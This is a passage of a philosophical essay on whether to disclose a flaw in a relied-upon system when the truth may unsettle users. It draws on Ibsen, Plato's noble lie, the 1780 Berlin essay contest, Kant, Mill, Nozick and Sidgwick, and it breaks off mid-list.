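# Whether to tell users that a system they rely on is flawed when the truth may unsettle them

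## The decision and its parts

Doctors, engineers, bank regulators and governments sometimes learn that a system the public relies on is flawed, and must then decide whether to say so. The decision is easy if the news can only help, but harder if they expect the truth to cause fear, loss of trust or disorder, because they then have a reason, good or bad, to leave the public with a false belief.

Henrik Ibsen's play *An Enemy of the People* (1882) is about such a decision. Thomas Stockmann is medical officer to the public baths of a small coastal town in Norway. The baths attract invalids and have begun to make the town rich. The year before, some visitors fell ill with typhoid and gastric fever, and everyone assumed they had brought the illness with them. Over the winter Stockmann came to doubt this and sent samples of the drinking water and sea water to a university. A chemist there has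 now reported that the water is full of decomposing organic matter and is dangerous both to drink and to bathe in. Stockmann expects his brother Peter, the mayor and chairman of the baths committee, to be glad of the warning, but Peter has found out that the repair would cost up to £20,000 and take at least two years. The baths would have to close in the meantime, and rival towns would take the visitors. Peter tells his brother to withhold the report and promises to raise the matter later, in private.

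The baths are a *system*, meaning something that people rely on without checking it themselves. Software, medical procedures, banks, sciences and moral codes are also systems. The foul water is the system's *flaw*, an error that the people who rely on it don't know about but would care about. Stockmann is a *holder*, a person or body that knows of the flaw and can reveal it, and the mayor becomes a second holder when he reads the report. The *users* are the visitors, sick people who pay high prices in the hope of a cure. The townspeople depend on the visitors for their income, not on the water for their health, and most of the quarrel in the play is about that income.

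### What the holder can do

A holder has roughly six options, ranging from the least truthful to the most. The characters in the play propose or try most of them.

1. **Lie.** When the news begins to leak, the mayor demands that Stockmann pretend to investigate further and then announce that the danger is much smaller than he had thought.
2. **Give vague reassurance.** Stockmann refuses, so the mayor writes an official statement for the newspaper. It mentions "certain possible defects" that the committee could remedy within its means. A statement like this can leave readers with a false belief even if every sentence in it is true.
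3. **Withhold.** The holder says nothing false and leaves users in an error they already have. This was the mayor's first demand.
4. **Disclose in part.** *Partial disclosure* means saying that a flaw exists while keeping back what it is, where it is or how bad it is. Nobody in the play tries it. A notice that the baths were closed because of a fault in the water supply would be an example.
5. **Disclose in stages.** Some people hear before others, or some facts come out before others. Stockmann comes close to this when he sends his report to the mayor and gives the newspaper editor a copy to print if the mayor refuses to act. In *coordinated disclosure*, a more formal version, the maker of a system hears of the flaw first and the public hears after a fix or a deadline.
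6. **Disclose fully.** Stockmann ends up wanting the newspaper to print every word. The editor and the printer are eager to do it until the mayor tells them that the town would have to pay for the repair.

### Lying, misleading and withholding

The first three options can all leave users equally wrong about the water. One way to distinguish them is by whether the speaker is lying. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, with the intention that the other person believe it to be true. The mayor says that the report has not convinced him. If he means it, he believes his public statement, so it is wrong but not a lie, though Stockmann is sure that he does not mean it.

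A person can also mislead by saying something true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Mary, whose boyfriend John asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. That is true, but she also went out with him the night before. Philosophers call this kind of answer a *palter*. Vague reassurance from a holder usually misleads in the same way.

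On the traditional definition, lying requires a statement, so withholding information is not lying unless people have agreed to treat silence as an answer. A prospective juror in California who stayed silent and kept his hand down in response to questions was guilty of perjury, because his silence stood for "no". The exception matters for some systems, such as a regulator's list of every restaurant that fails inspection, where diners will read a missing name as a pass.

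Philosophers disagree about whether withholding information is a form of deception. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, defines deception roughly as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs, and treats withholding information as different. In 1977, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan gave a broader account, on which one can deceive "by omission", by letting a person go on believing something false, as parents do when they leave a child's belief in Santa Claus alone. Some silences can be described more mildly as keeping a person in the dark, but a person in the dark merely lacks knowledge, such as what the capital of Estonia is. Most users of a flawed system hold a false belief, like someone who thinks the capital is Riga. The visitors to the baths, for example, believe that the water will do them good.

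They believe it partly because of Stockmann. He has praised the baths in the newspaper and in pamphlets for years, and another article, which he wrote in the winter, is waiting to be printed when the play begins. Printing it now would be deception, so he stops it. But the older articles remain unretracted. A holder who once vouched for a system helped cause the false belief that silence would leave uncorrected, and cannot easily claim to be a bystander.

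Most people think lying is worse than keeping quiet. The philosopher Sissela Bok expressed this view as the claim that every lie needs a justification, but not every secret does. Mahon, in *Secrets vs. Lies*, disagrees about secrets, arguing that keeping one may also need a justification, though a weaker one than a lie would. On this account, no justification is needed for *reticence*, which is leaving out something that has no bearing on the exchange, such as one's salary in a chat with a stranger on a plane. Silence about the baths would be hard to describe as reticence, since the visitors are paying for healthy water.

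The philosopher Jennifer Saul disputes the view that misleading people is generally better than lying to them. As Webber (2023) summarises her argument, a lie and a misleading truth need not differ in what the speaker intends or in what results, and they hardly differ in the means. Fallis, in *Lying and omissions*, adds that half-truths and other deceptive omissions can be as misleading and as dangerous as outright lies. A partial disclosure is a half-truth if the holder describes a small part of the fault as though it were the whole. If the holder instead says "there is a fault, and we are not yet giving the details", users know that they have not been told everything.

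### Harm from reaction and harm from misuse

The question arises because true information can do harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) gave the subject its standard vocabulary. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper lists several dozen kinds but does not try to estimate how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. The list therefore shows what could go wrong, but does not by itself give someone who holds such information a reason to expect harm.

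For a holder, the important division is between two groups of these hazards. *Misuse harm* is harm done by a third party who exploits the flaw after learning of it. Several of Bostrom's types belong in this group. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard can arise without such details, because merely knowing that a thing is possible may be enough for a capable developer. An attention hazard can arise even from public facts, because an adversary has many avenues to search and a warning narrows them. An enemy hazard is the general case in which an opponent grows stronger by learning something, like a burglar who learns where the money is and when the owner will be home.

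*Reaction harm* comes from how users respond to the truth. Bad news makes people sad or anxious, which Bostrom calls a psychological reaction hazard, or a disappointment hazard when the harm is simply that of receiving bad news. Patients may also refuse a treatment that would still have been good for them. Other reaction harms depend on what people expect of one another. Honest and trusting people do well when corruption is rare but are easily exploited when it is widespread, so true news about how much corruption there is can make people less honest and leave everyone worse off. This is a norm hazard. A bank run is similar, since depositors who hear that a bank is weak have reason to withdraw before the others do. Some facts that people privately know do harm only when someone says them aloud, as in Bostrom's example of two gentlemen in a small room, one of whom has broken wind. He calls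 this a recognition hazard.

The two kinds of harm call for different remedies. To prevent misuse, the holder would naturally tell those who can repair the flaw and keep the details from hostile people until it is repaired. Users might well support this temporary silence. With reaction harm, withholding details may be wrong, because users who hear only that something is wrong cannot tell whether it concerns them. Bostrom notes that when the danger lies in partial information, the best response may be to provide more of it, and that for some other hazards the answer is to choose the format and context with care. A depositor may need to hear which savings are safe, and a patient which test to take. A holder who faces both kinds of harm at once has a hard choice, since the details that would calm users may be the ones an attacker needs.

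Only reaction harm raises the question of comforting falsehood. A *comforting falsehood* is a false belief that spares its believers distress, whether somebody planted it or only left it uncorrected. A company that keeps quiet about a weak lock until it can replace it is trying to keep burglars out. The owners' peace of mind is a by-product, and the company would lose nothing by telling them if burglars could not find out. A holder who fears the users' reaction, however, wants the users themselves not to know. This gives holders a motive to cite misuse when they are really worried about reaction or their own reputation. Bostrom observes that policies to restrict information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy.

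The mayor in Ibsen's play fears how visitors will react to news of the foul water. Nobody could use the water as a weapon, and rival resorts would profit from the news only because visitors would choose to go elsewhere. Whether that reaction is a harm depends on whose side one takes, since visitors who stay away are protecting themselves from poisoned water. Bostrom makes a related point that when accurate information helps the police catch a criminal, the criminal is worse off, but this can be a good thing, in which case it should not count as a risk. The town's householders are not criminals, and many of them would lose their living because of a mistake by officials. Still, the bad pipes would cause much of that loss even if the news came out more gently.

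### Whether users can act, whether anyone can repair the flaw, and whether it will come out

A flaw is *actionable* if users could protect themselves against it once they knew of it. The flaw in the baths plainly is, since visitors can stay at home. Bostrom describes the opposite case, a mother on her deathbed whose only son has been killed in a war. If the letter telling her arrives quickly, she will spend her last days in agony, and if it is late, she will die in peace. Knowing will not save her son, so she seems to lose very little by not being told. Yet Bostrom points out that she might want to change her will. Holders do not always know what users would do with the truth, and may call a flaw unactionable because they have thought only of the most obvious action. Some hospital cases fall between these two. In a large-scale adverse event, a failure may have harmed many patients, though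 the risk to each is often very low.

The prospect of repair matters because a repair can end the silence. If engineers can fix a flaw in a month, withholding the truth until then exposes users for a month to a risk they don't know about. The mayor's promise is much looser. He gives no date and says only that the committee may consider improvements at a reasonable expense, while the water goes on making people ill. Disclosure might speed up the repair by making delay embarrassing. Even after a repair, the visitors who caught typhoid the previous year would still not know why. Other flaws may have no repair. If moral error theory is right, for instance, moral judgments aim to state facts but are all false, and it is not obvious what fixing the system would mean.

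Users may also find out anyway. Bostrom says that when people are bound to hear bad news eventually, the disappointment is in a sense already "committed" when the bad event happens. Silence then only postpones the distress, and users may later learn of the silence as well as the flaw. Stockmann tells his brother that such defects must come to light sooner or later, and by the next morning his daughter has told her grandfather and the newspaper has the story. Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls rather dull, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. The deathbed case is different because there is a real chance that the mother will never know. How often a holder can count on such a chance is a factual question, and holders who would prefer to keep quiet have an incentive to overestimate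 it.

### Whether to tell, when and how, and who decides

The decision therefore involves three questions: whether to tell users at all, when to tell them, and how. The first depends on how the truth may affect them and how ignorance may. On timing, even Stockmann, who later declares that he would rather ruin his town than see it flourish on a lie, keeps his suspicion from his own family until he has the chemist's letter. Few people would want someone to announce every suspicion the day it arises or to put off telling users indefinitely, which leaves a wide range of possible times to choose from.

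The remaining question is who should decide, and in Ibsen's play every candidate has a stake in the answer. The mayor was responsible for where the pipes were laid. Stockmann opposed that plan and looks forward to being vindicated. The editor sees a chance to break the power of the town's officials, and the householders do not want to pay. When Stockmann calls a public meeting, the citizens refuse to hear him on the baths. He tells them that the majority is never right, and they vote, with only a drunken man dissenting, that he is an enemy of the people. Some philosophers would also require any policy of silence to meet the *publicity condition*, which holds that those who adopt a policy must be able to state it openly to the people it affects. In the play those people are the visitors, and neither brother proposes to ask them.

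## Philosophical arguments on truth and comforting falsehood

### Plato's noble lie

The most famous defence of a comforting falsehood is in Plato's *Republic*, a dialogue of the fourth century BC in which Socrates and his friends design an ideal city. A few people rule it, soldiers help them, and farmers and craftsmen make up the rest. Socrates says the city also needs a falsehood, which translators usually call the noble lie (414b–415d). He is embarrassed to tell it, and his friend Glaucon has to coax it out of him.

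The citizens are to be told that their childhood and education were a dream, and that they really spent those years underground, where the earth formed them along with their weapons and tools before sending them up into the light. So they must defend the land as their mother and treat other citizens as brothers. They are also to be told that the god who made them mixed gold into those fit to rule, silver into the soldiers, and iron and bronze into the farmers and craftsmen. Children mostly take after their parents, but the rulers must move a bronze child of golden parents down and a golden child of bronze parents up. An oracle foretells that the city will fall if a person of iron or bronze ever guards it.

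Socrates hopes that the tale of the earth will make people loyal to the city and to each other, and that the tale of the metals will make them accept their rank. He wants to persuade the rulers themselves first, then the soldiers, then everyone else. Glaucon thinks the first generation could never be made to believe the tales, though their descendants might. Socrates answers that even this would do some good.

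Earlier in the dialogue (389b), Socrates compares falsehood to a drug that only a doctor should handle. Rulers may lie for the good of the city, but a citizen who lies to the rulers is like a patient who lies to the doctor. A good doctor understands the illness and the drug better than the patient does, wants a cure, and watches for side effects. Plato's rulers train until they are fifty to gain a similar understanding of the city, and few people who withhold an unsettling truth can claim as much. Yet Socrates would prefer the rulers to believe the story about the metals too, which would leave nobody to watch for its side effects. If sorting citizens by metal began to produce bad rulers, no one in the city would know that the metals were an invention.

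In Plato's *Republic*, the city's founders introduce a false belief, whereas someone who discovers a flaw in a system usually finds that its users already hold one. In the eighteenth century, Frederick II of Prussia and the mathematician Jean d'Alembert disagreed about how much that difference matters, and their argument led to a public essay competition.

### The Berlin contest of 1780

In 1777 the Royal Prussian Academy of Sciences announced an essay contest on whether deceiving the people benefits them, either by leading them into new errors or by keeping them in the ones they have. *Do the People Benefit from Being Deceived?* (Décultot, 2023) counts 42 entries, the most for any contest the Academy held that century. Kant in the Classroom's *Academy of Sciences Essay Contests* puts the usual number at about a dozen.

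The Academy's philosophers had first announced an obscure question about the nature of "primitive force". Jean le Rond d'Alembert, the French mathematician who had edited the *Encyclopédie* with Denis Diderot, told King Frederick II that people were laughing at it, and suggested asking instead whether it can be useful to deceive the people. Frederick had been debating this with him by letter since 1769, and ordered the Academy to make the change. Lim (2017), in *Frederick the Great and Jean le Rond d'Alembert on Philosophy*, argues that d'Alembert had the upper hand and was recruiting the king to his own campaign to make philosophy publicly useful.

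The academicians then changed the wording so that contestants had to consider the benefit to the people rather than to whoever deceives them. The French word they used, *trompé*, can mean "mistaken" as well as "deceived", so the question covered comforting falsehoods that were merely left uncorrected as well as those that were planted.

Frederick had leaned towards leaving some errors alone since his youth. *Enlightenment for the Common People?* (Lifschitz, 2026) describes a dialogue Frederick wrote in 1738, in which the narrator would rather not correct the false beliefs of a dying patient, or of a madman who thinks he is in heaven. In April 1770 Frederick made a more political version of this argument to d'Alembert. He wrote that if this were the first day of the world, he would say that deceiving the people is not useful, because superstition would not yet exist and nobody should introduce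 it. But people now had it from childhood, and taking it away would be clumsy and even dangerous.

On this view, one should not introduce an error but may leave an existing one uncorrected. Frederick departed from the first part of this view in the same letter. He excused new deceptions by Roman politicians who had used omens to calm riots, and by generals who had won their soldiers' confidence by pretending to consult a nymph or a sacred deer. He thought anyone who has to lead a crowd towards one goal will sometimes need illusions. Someone who begins by leaving an error alone can also end up introducing new ones, since keeping a belief alive may require more falsehoods once people start to doubt it.

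Frederick the Great gave several reasons for leaving the people in error. Most of them worked all day and did not read. Superstition would also grow back, even in a colony founded by unbelievers. He guessed that this would take less than thirty years in a 1770 pamphlet, which Treuherz discusses at length in *Useful Lies*. The pamphlet attacked the *Essay on Prejudices*, an anonymous book usually attributed to the philosopher d'Holbach, which held that everyone needs truth and that error is always dangerous. Frederick asked what anyone would gain by correcting a man whose illusions make him happy. These reasons support different conclusions. If superstition always grows back, correcting it is a waste of effort, but that doesn't make the correction harmful. Only the man's happiness is a reason to prefer that he stay wrong.

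D'Alembert thought that one should always teach people the truth. In March 1770 he wrote that people lived on superstition because nobody had offered them anything better, and that they would have chosen reason if they had met reason and absurdity for the first time on the same day. He thought reason would prevail even if it came late, as long as it persisted. He also discussed a remark that contemporaries attributed to the writer Fontenelle, that if he had a hand full of truths he would take care not to open it. D'Alembert wanted to open the hand one finger at a time. He said that philosophers who open it suddenly have their fists cut off, and that those who keep it shut fail in their duty to humanity. In another letter he compared this gradual method to building a better house beside the old one and waiting for everyone to move.

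The two men agreed that truth should come out slowly but disagreed about whether all of it should come out. D'Alembert's image suggests that we can tell gradual release from indefinite silence by asking the holder when he will open the next finger. It also mixes two reasons for going slowly. People attached to an old belief may need time, but the philosopher is the one who loses a fist, so part of d'Alembert's caution protects the speaker.

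On 25 May 1780 the Academy's philosophers decided to divide the contest's prize, a gold medal worth 50 ducats, between one essay that answered yes and one that answered no. The king had barred essays that attacked any government.

Rudolf Zacharias Becker won a prize for arguing that deceiving the people does not benefit them. By "the people" he meant everyone who does not study, including much of the nobility. Décultot identifies perfectibility, a natural drive in all human beings to improve their situation, as the central idea of his argument. Becker held that laws and policies are useful only if they help people improve their situation, and that false beliefs hinder this. A government that hides its subjects' real condition behind imaginary prosperity therefore wrongs them. It also weakens itself, since a state is only as strong as its members. Becker thought that only a bad government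 gains from illusion, because it fears people's anger at what it takes from them. A good government would allow complete freedom of the press. Its subjects would be educated enough to despise foolish writings and grateful enough to obey.

This argument works best for errors about things people could improve. It applies less well to a belief that consoles someone for a loss nobody can repair. Becker denied that religious opinions give pleasant feelings and said that they lower courage and detach people from society, but many believers would have disagreed. His calm about the press also depends on an educated public, while Frederick worried about what to do before there was one.

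Frédéric de Castillon won the prize for the affirmative side. He argued that error is made for the multitude, which includes people of every class, and that misleading them can be useful in politics as well as in religion. Like the king, he doubted that reason is universal or that it makes people happy. But he excluded from the multitude only the few who deserve the name of philosopher, and they seldom govern. The multitude therefore probably includes many of the ministers and clergy who would have to decide which errors are useful. Another contestant, Bernard Nicolas Lorinet, objected that it is impious to hold that people need deception to be happy, as though God had failed to provide for their happiness.

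The marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician and philosopher, also answered no, in a response that Lim calls vehement and that was not published until 1790. Its title replaces the Academy's "the people" with "*men*", so the question of whether it is useful to be deceived covers the educated too. The politician Mirabeau also reworded the question, asking in 1788 whether there are useful errors that one should prevent anyone from exposing. This is close to the question a holder faces. He thought the Academy had behaved like a congregation of friars by rewarding both answers.

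Many opponents of deception claimed that truth is always useful. The philosopher Helvétius wrote in 1769 that a few men may have an interest in deceiving but nobody has an interest in being deceived. Diderot wrote that a person cannot be mistaken about anything without harming himself. One harmless mistake is enough to refute Diderot. Bostrom's example of a dying mother, who would spend her last days in peace if a letter about her son came late, is at least a difficult case for Helvétius. Ruling out every comforting falsehood would require an argument that does not depend on usefulness.

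### Kant, Constant and the murderer at the door

In 1797, Immanuel Kant argued for a stricter duty of truthfulness than most people accepted at the time. The *Encyclopédie*, as Treuherz notes, distinguished a lie from a permissible falsehood, such as one that calms a violent man or persuades a sick person to take medicine. The Swiss-French writer Benjamin Constant had recently criticised "a German philosopher" for holding that it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether our friend is hiding in our house. Constant thought that society would be impossible if people took the duty of truthfulness so strictly. He argued that one person's duty corresponds to another person's right, so we owe the truth only to someone who has a right to it, and nobody has a right to a truth that harms others.

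Kant accepted the example as his own and defended the conclusion in a short essay, *On a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy*. He argued that contracts, and all the rights that rest on them, depend on people being able to believe what others declare. A liar helps destroy that trust, and so wrongs humanity in general even if he hurts no one in particular. Truthfulness is therefore a duty to everyone, however much harm may follow. Kant added that a liar is responsible for harm his lie causes by bad luck. Suppose the friend has slipped out unseen, and the lie sends the murderer back into the street, where he finds the friend and kills him. Kant thought the liar would share the blame for the death, whereas someone who told the truth would not be to blame if the truth led to harm.

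Few philosophers accept this conclusion. It is hard to see why the householder should be responsible for a disaster he could not foresee but not for one he could. The lie would also do little to damage contracts, since hardly anyone who heard about it would trust the householder less.

Even if Kant is right about lying, his argument does not forbid withholding the truth. He limits the duty to statements that one cannot avoid making, so a householder who can keep quiet or shut the door does not violate it by doing so. Kant also distinguished silence from lying in his own life. In 1766 he wrote to Moses Mendelssohn that he was convinced of many things he would never have the courage to say, but that he would never say anything he did not believe. When King Frederick William II reprimanded him in 1794 for his writings on religion, he promised to be silent on the subject. He noted privately that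 everything one says must be true, but that one need not say every truth in public.

Kant's rule forbids holders the first of their options, the lie, and any silence that people have agreed to treat as a statement. It does not require them to disclose a flaw unprompted, but it limits how they can answer once a user asks. If a visitor to Ibsen's baths asks the mayor whether the water is safe, he may refuse to answer but may not say yes, and she will probably infer from his refusal that it is unsafe.

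Kant's objection to false promises in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) bears more directly on silence. He objects partly because the victim cannot agree to the way the promiser is treating him. Similarly, a holder who keeps quiet for fear of the users' reaction can do so only while they don't know it is happening. The holder might answer that people can agree to a policy in advance, without knowing when it applies to them. Patients, for example, might accept that a laboratory will not report every trivial mix-up. This answer only works for policies the holder could announce, which brings back the publicity condition. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick doubted that morality always has to meet that condition.

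Constant's principle, which Kant thought too lax, protects users better than Kant's own. If anyone has a right to the truth about the water, the person paying to drink it does, and silence denies her that right as surely as a lie would. Constant makes an exception for truths that harm *others*. This exception fits misuse harm well, since a lock's owner has no right to a public notice that would also show burglars how to open it. It does not fit reaction harm when only the person who hears the news suffers. A bank run lies between the two, because the depositors who withdraw first do so at the expense of those who come later.

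### Acting on one's real situation

Constant did not explain where a right to the truth comes from. Many modern philosophers would ground it in autonomy, a person's authority over the direction of her own life. A visitor deciding whether to take the waters weighs their benefits against the cost and trouble of the journey. If the mayor hides the foul water, she still makes that decision, but on a false belief about the baths. Sissela Bok, in *Lying* (1978), says that people who discover a serious deception resent having been unable to choose for themselves on the best information available. The resentment can be reasonable even if they would have made the same choice, because someone else weighed risks that were theirs to weigh.

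This argument has limits. Nobody wants to hear about every fault in every system, so autonomy can only require disclosing the facts that users would care about, and the holder has to guess which these are. People may also use their autonomy to refuse information. Someone with a family history of an incurable disease may tell her doctor that she does not want her test result, but she can refuse only because she knows there is one. A holder who stays silent on the assumption that users would rather not know has made the choice for them. Partial disclosure sometimes solves this problem. For example, a hospital can write to patients that it has found an error in its records and ask whether they want the details. But the letter itself will frighten some people, including a few who would have been happier without it.

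Fear can also make people worse at deciding. A crowd that hears of a fire while gathered near one narrow door may not act on its real situation at all, so an usher has good reason to open the other doors before speaking. But that takes only a minute or two, and the mayor wanted to postpone the subject indefinitely.

People who withhold a flaw from users often say they are protecting trust. A health ministry may fear that parents will refuse all vaccines if they hear about one bad batch. Those who favour disclosure usually answer that users will lose more trust if they also discover the silence, but this prediction may be wrong in a given case. Another answer does not depend on discovery. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures that people need to be able to place their trust well, and that deception damages this ability more than secrecy does. Silence leaves parents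 trusting a bad batch. The ministry can fairly reply that parents who refuse the good batches after disclosure are also making a mistake. To prevent both mistakes, it would have to say which batch is bad and how it knows the others are safe, and parents would have to believe it.

### The experience machine

All these arguments weaken when the truth would change no decision and will never be discovered. The objection to a comforting falsehood then depends on the claim that being wrong is bad for a person even if it never causes her distress or leads her to make a mistake. The standard support for this claim is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974).

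Nozick imagines that neuropsychologists can give a person any experiences she likes by stimulating her brain while she floats in a tank. She chooses the experiences in advance, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, and while she is in the tank she believes they are really happening. Nozick expects most readers to refuse such a life, and if they do, something must matter to them besides how life feels from the inside. He suggests that people want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than anything human beings have made.

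Only the last of these reasons for refusing the machine is plainly about truth. Someone could refuse it because she wants to do things, and have no objection to a false belief that leaves her free to do them. The machine also replaces a whole life, while a comforting falsehood usually concerns one part of it. A man who wrongly believes that his savings are safe still has real friends and writes real letters.

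Experiments have also cast doubt on what the refusal shows. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been connected to Nozick's machine by mistake and that their life so far was unreal. They could stay or return to their real life. When he told them nothing about that life, 46 per cent chose to stay. Half stayed when he said that in reality they were rich artists living in Monaco, and 87 per cent stayed when he said they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison. If people cared above all about contact with reality, far more should have left. De Brigard thinks that many people who refuse the machine do so because they prefer the life they already have, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias.

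Dan Weijers, in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), found that 84 per cent of his students refused a version of Nozick's offer of life in the machine, often for reasons the thought experiment was meant to rule out, such as the chance that the machine would break. When he asked what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half their life in the machine and half outside, a small majority chose the machine. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill that gives pleasant experiences, and more people accepted, which suggests that some of the resistance is to the tank and electrodes in Nozick's version.

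These results do not show that only experience matters. About half of De Brigard's students would have given up everyone they knew to live in the real world, even without knowing what their life there would be like. A survey of preferences also cannot settle what is good for people. But Nozick's example works only if nearly everyone reacts the same way and the explanation is obvious, and neither condition holds. It supports the weaker claim that many people care about reality for its own sake and will give up some comfort for it, but not an unlimited amount.

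De Brigard's version is also closer to the situation of users, who are already mistaken about the system. His students' answers give some psychological support to Frederick's distinction, since people seem to object much less to remaining in a false life than to entering one. But the answers do not support Frederick's policy, because the students chose after being told the truth, and users kept in ignorance never get that choice.

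### Useful beliefs and life-lies

John Stuart Mill considered the case for comfort more carefully than Frederick had. In *Utility of Religion*, published posthumously in 1874, he grants that religious belief might be useful even if the evidence does not support it. He also remarks that people begin to praise a belief for its usefulness once they are no longer sure it is true, and that they are then asking unbelievers to practise a well-meant hypocrisy.

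Mill divides the benefits of religion into those for society and those for the individual. Religion is supposed to make people behave morally, but Mill thinks that most of this effect comes from early education, authority and public opinion, which would support any moral code just as well if everyone taught it. He supports this by comparing two oaths. Witnesses in court took their oaths seriously because others would despise a perjurer, while students who swore to obey their university's statutes broke the same kind of oath without a thought because nobody minded. Mill also argues that religious backing makes bad moral rules harder to correct, because people believe the rules came from God.

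Consolation is harder to replace. Mill proposes a "religion of humanity", in which people would find meaning in the future of the human race, and he expects that happier people would be less troubled by death. But he admits that those who lose the hope of seeing their dead again lose something real. In *Theism*, a later essay in the same volume, he suggests that a person may hope for an afterlife without believing in it, as long as she does not mistake the hope for evidence. This gives some comfort without a falsehood, but it will not help everyone. A widow who has been certain of meeting her husband again may find little comfort in the mere possibility.

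Mill had already given a more general answer in *On Liberty* (1859), writing that "the truth of an opinion is part of its utility". Whether a belief is useful is as open to dispute as the belief itself. Someone who knows of the flaw and says that users are better off unaware of it could be wrong, and by staying silent they prevent the users, who have the best evidence, from testing that claim. Frederick could say that his subjects were happy with their illusions because none of them could compare those illusions with the truth.

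Ibsen's *The Wild Duck* (1884), which followed *An Enemy of the People* by two years, is a much darker play about disclosure. Hjalmar Ekdal, a lazy photographer who believes he is about to make a great invention, lives contentedly with his wife Gina and their daughter Hedvig. His old friend Gregers Werle finds out that Gina was once involved with Gregers's father, a rich merchant who then helped to arrange the marriage and set Hjalmar up in business. Hedvig may be the merchant's child. Gregers believes that a true marriage must rest on truth, so he tells Hjalmar, expecting him to forgive Gina and begin the marriage anew. Hjalmar instead turns away from Hedvig, who adores him. Gregers advises her to prove her love by sacrificing her pet wild duck, and she takes a pistol into the loft and shoots herself.

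Dr Relling, who lives downstairs, has taken the opposite approach with Hjalmar. He encourages the dream of the invention, and says that if you take away an average man's "life-lie" you take away his happiness too. By the end of the play it is hard not to wish Gregers had listened to him. Hjalmar was happy and could do nothing about an affair that ended before his marriage, and the person who died was a girl of about fourteen who had no part in the deception.

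The case against Gregers is stronger than the case for Relling, however. Gregers does not know whether Hedvig is Hjalmar's daughter, and Gina says she does not know either, so he ruins the family's peace without knowing the whole truth. He misjudges Hjalmar completely. He also hates his father and has his own reasons for wanting the story out. When Hedvig is in despair, he gives her a riddle about sacrifice instead of help. Gina might have told Hjalmar herself, years before, with far less harm. But Relling's treatment needs a doctor in the building to maintain the illusion, and it fails as soon as Gregers, who knows about the affair, rents a room in the Ekdals' flat. A play can show how a disclosure might go wrong, but not how often that happens. Relling's rule about the average man is a guess, and he does not think he needs a falsehood himself, although he prescribes them to his neighbours.

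### How strong the presumption is

Together, these arguments support telling users about a flaw unless there is a good reason not to. How good that reason has to be depends mainly on whether anything can be done about the flaw.

If users could protect themselves, nearly every argument for telling them the truth applies. Withholding it undermines a choice they have to make and leaves them trusting a system that does not deserve it. As Becker saw, they also cannot improve a situation they do not understand. Their distress is a weak reason for silence, because most people would accept an upsetting evening to avoid typhoid. Danger to others, as in a bank run, is a stronger reason, but it mostly justifies preparing first and then telling people, with instructions. Only an extreme case would justify leaving them at risk indefinitely when a warning could have saved them.

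The presumption in favour of disclosure is weaker when nobody can act on the flaw. It then rests on the value many people place on knowing how things really are, the chance that whoever holds the information may have overlooked a use for it, and the damage if people discover the silence. Kindness can outweigh these reasons. The dying mother is a persuasive example because she is one person with a few days to live, her family knows her well, and she has not asked. These conditions seldom hold for flawed systems. A hospital with ten thousand former patients cannot know which of them are like the mother and which would be furious to learn that someone had protected them. Saying nothing treats all of them as fragile, but writing to everyone will distress some for no practical gain. The philosophical arguments alone do not settle such a case, because the answer depends on how many patients there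 are of each kind and how badly the news would hurt them.

None of the arguments makes a duty to disclose absolute. Only Kant's is meant to hold without exception, and it applies only to false statements. The distinction between lying and silence still puts a practical limit on silence, even for someone who rejects Kant's view that lying to a murderer is wrong. Withholding a flaw that users cannot act on may be defensible while nobody asks about it. Once a patient asks, the hospital can keep her comfortable only by lying to her, which requires a much better reason than saying nothing did.

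## When the flawed system is morality itself

Most people rely on a moral code without examining its foundations, and occasionally a philosopher concludes that the code is mistaken. The mistake may be local, such as a rule that is too strict, or it may lie in the foundations themselves. Either way, the philosopher must decide whether to tell the people who rely on the code. This is unusually difficult because the philosopher doubts the ordinary morality that a doctor, for example, could use to decide whether to tell patients about an error.

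### Sidgwick's case for secrecy

Henry Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) works out what a person in this position should do. Sidgwick was a utilitarian, which means he thought an act is right if it produces at least as much happiness overall as any alternative. He believed that the common rules about telling the truth, keeping promises and obeying the law generally make people happier. But the rules are too simple to fit every situation, so following them sometimes does harm, and a utilitarian will want to make exceptions.

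Some exceptions cause no trouble. Suppose a neighbour asks a man how he voted in a secret ballot, and he lies. Lying is usually bad because it misleads the hearer and weakens trust in what people say. Here, misleading the neighbour is useful, and if people stop believing what others say about their votes, the ballot becomes more secret. These reasons hold for every voter, so the exception is a new rule, slightly more complicated than "never lie", and a utilitarian would be glad if everyone followed it.

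Other acts do good only while few people do them. An army marching over a bridge may break it, but nobody would say that a single traveller tends to destroy it. Kant held that a right act must rest on a principle one could will everyone to follow. Sidgwick accepts that what is right for one person must be right for anyone in the same circumstances, but he counts among those circumstances the person's belief that few others will do the same. His example is celibacy. Humanity would die out if everyone chose it, but people don't condemn a bachelor, because they expect enough others to have children.

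Sidgwick thinks the same excuse works differently for a liar. Telling people that celibacy is permissible does not reduce their desire to marry, but telling them that they may lie as long as most people are honest would make them less honest, since their reluctance to lie depends on believing that lying is wrong. A person could therefore use this permission only while most others did not know about it.

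Even the harmless kind of exception may be dangerous to teach. A community of clear-headed utilitarians could handle the complicated rule, while actual people might remember only that lying is sometimes fine. The utilitarian has to consider who is listening, and Sidgwick draws four conclusions:

1. It may be right to do something, and recommend it privately, when it would be wrong to advocate it openly.
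2. It may be right to teach one group what it would be wrong to teach another.
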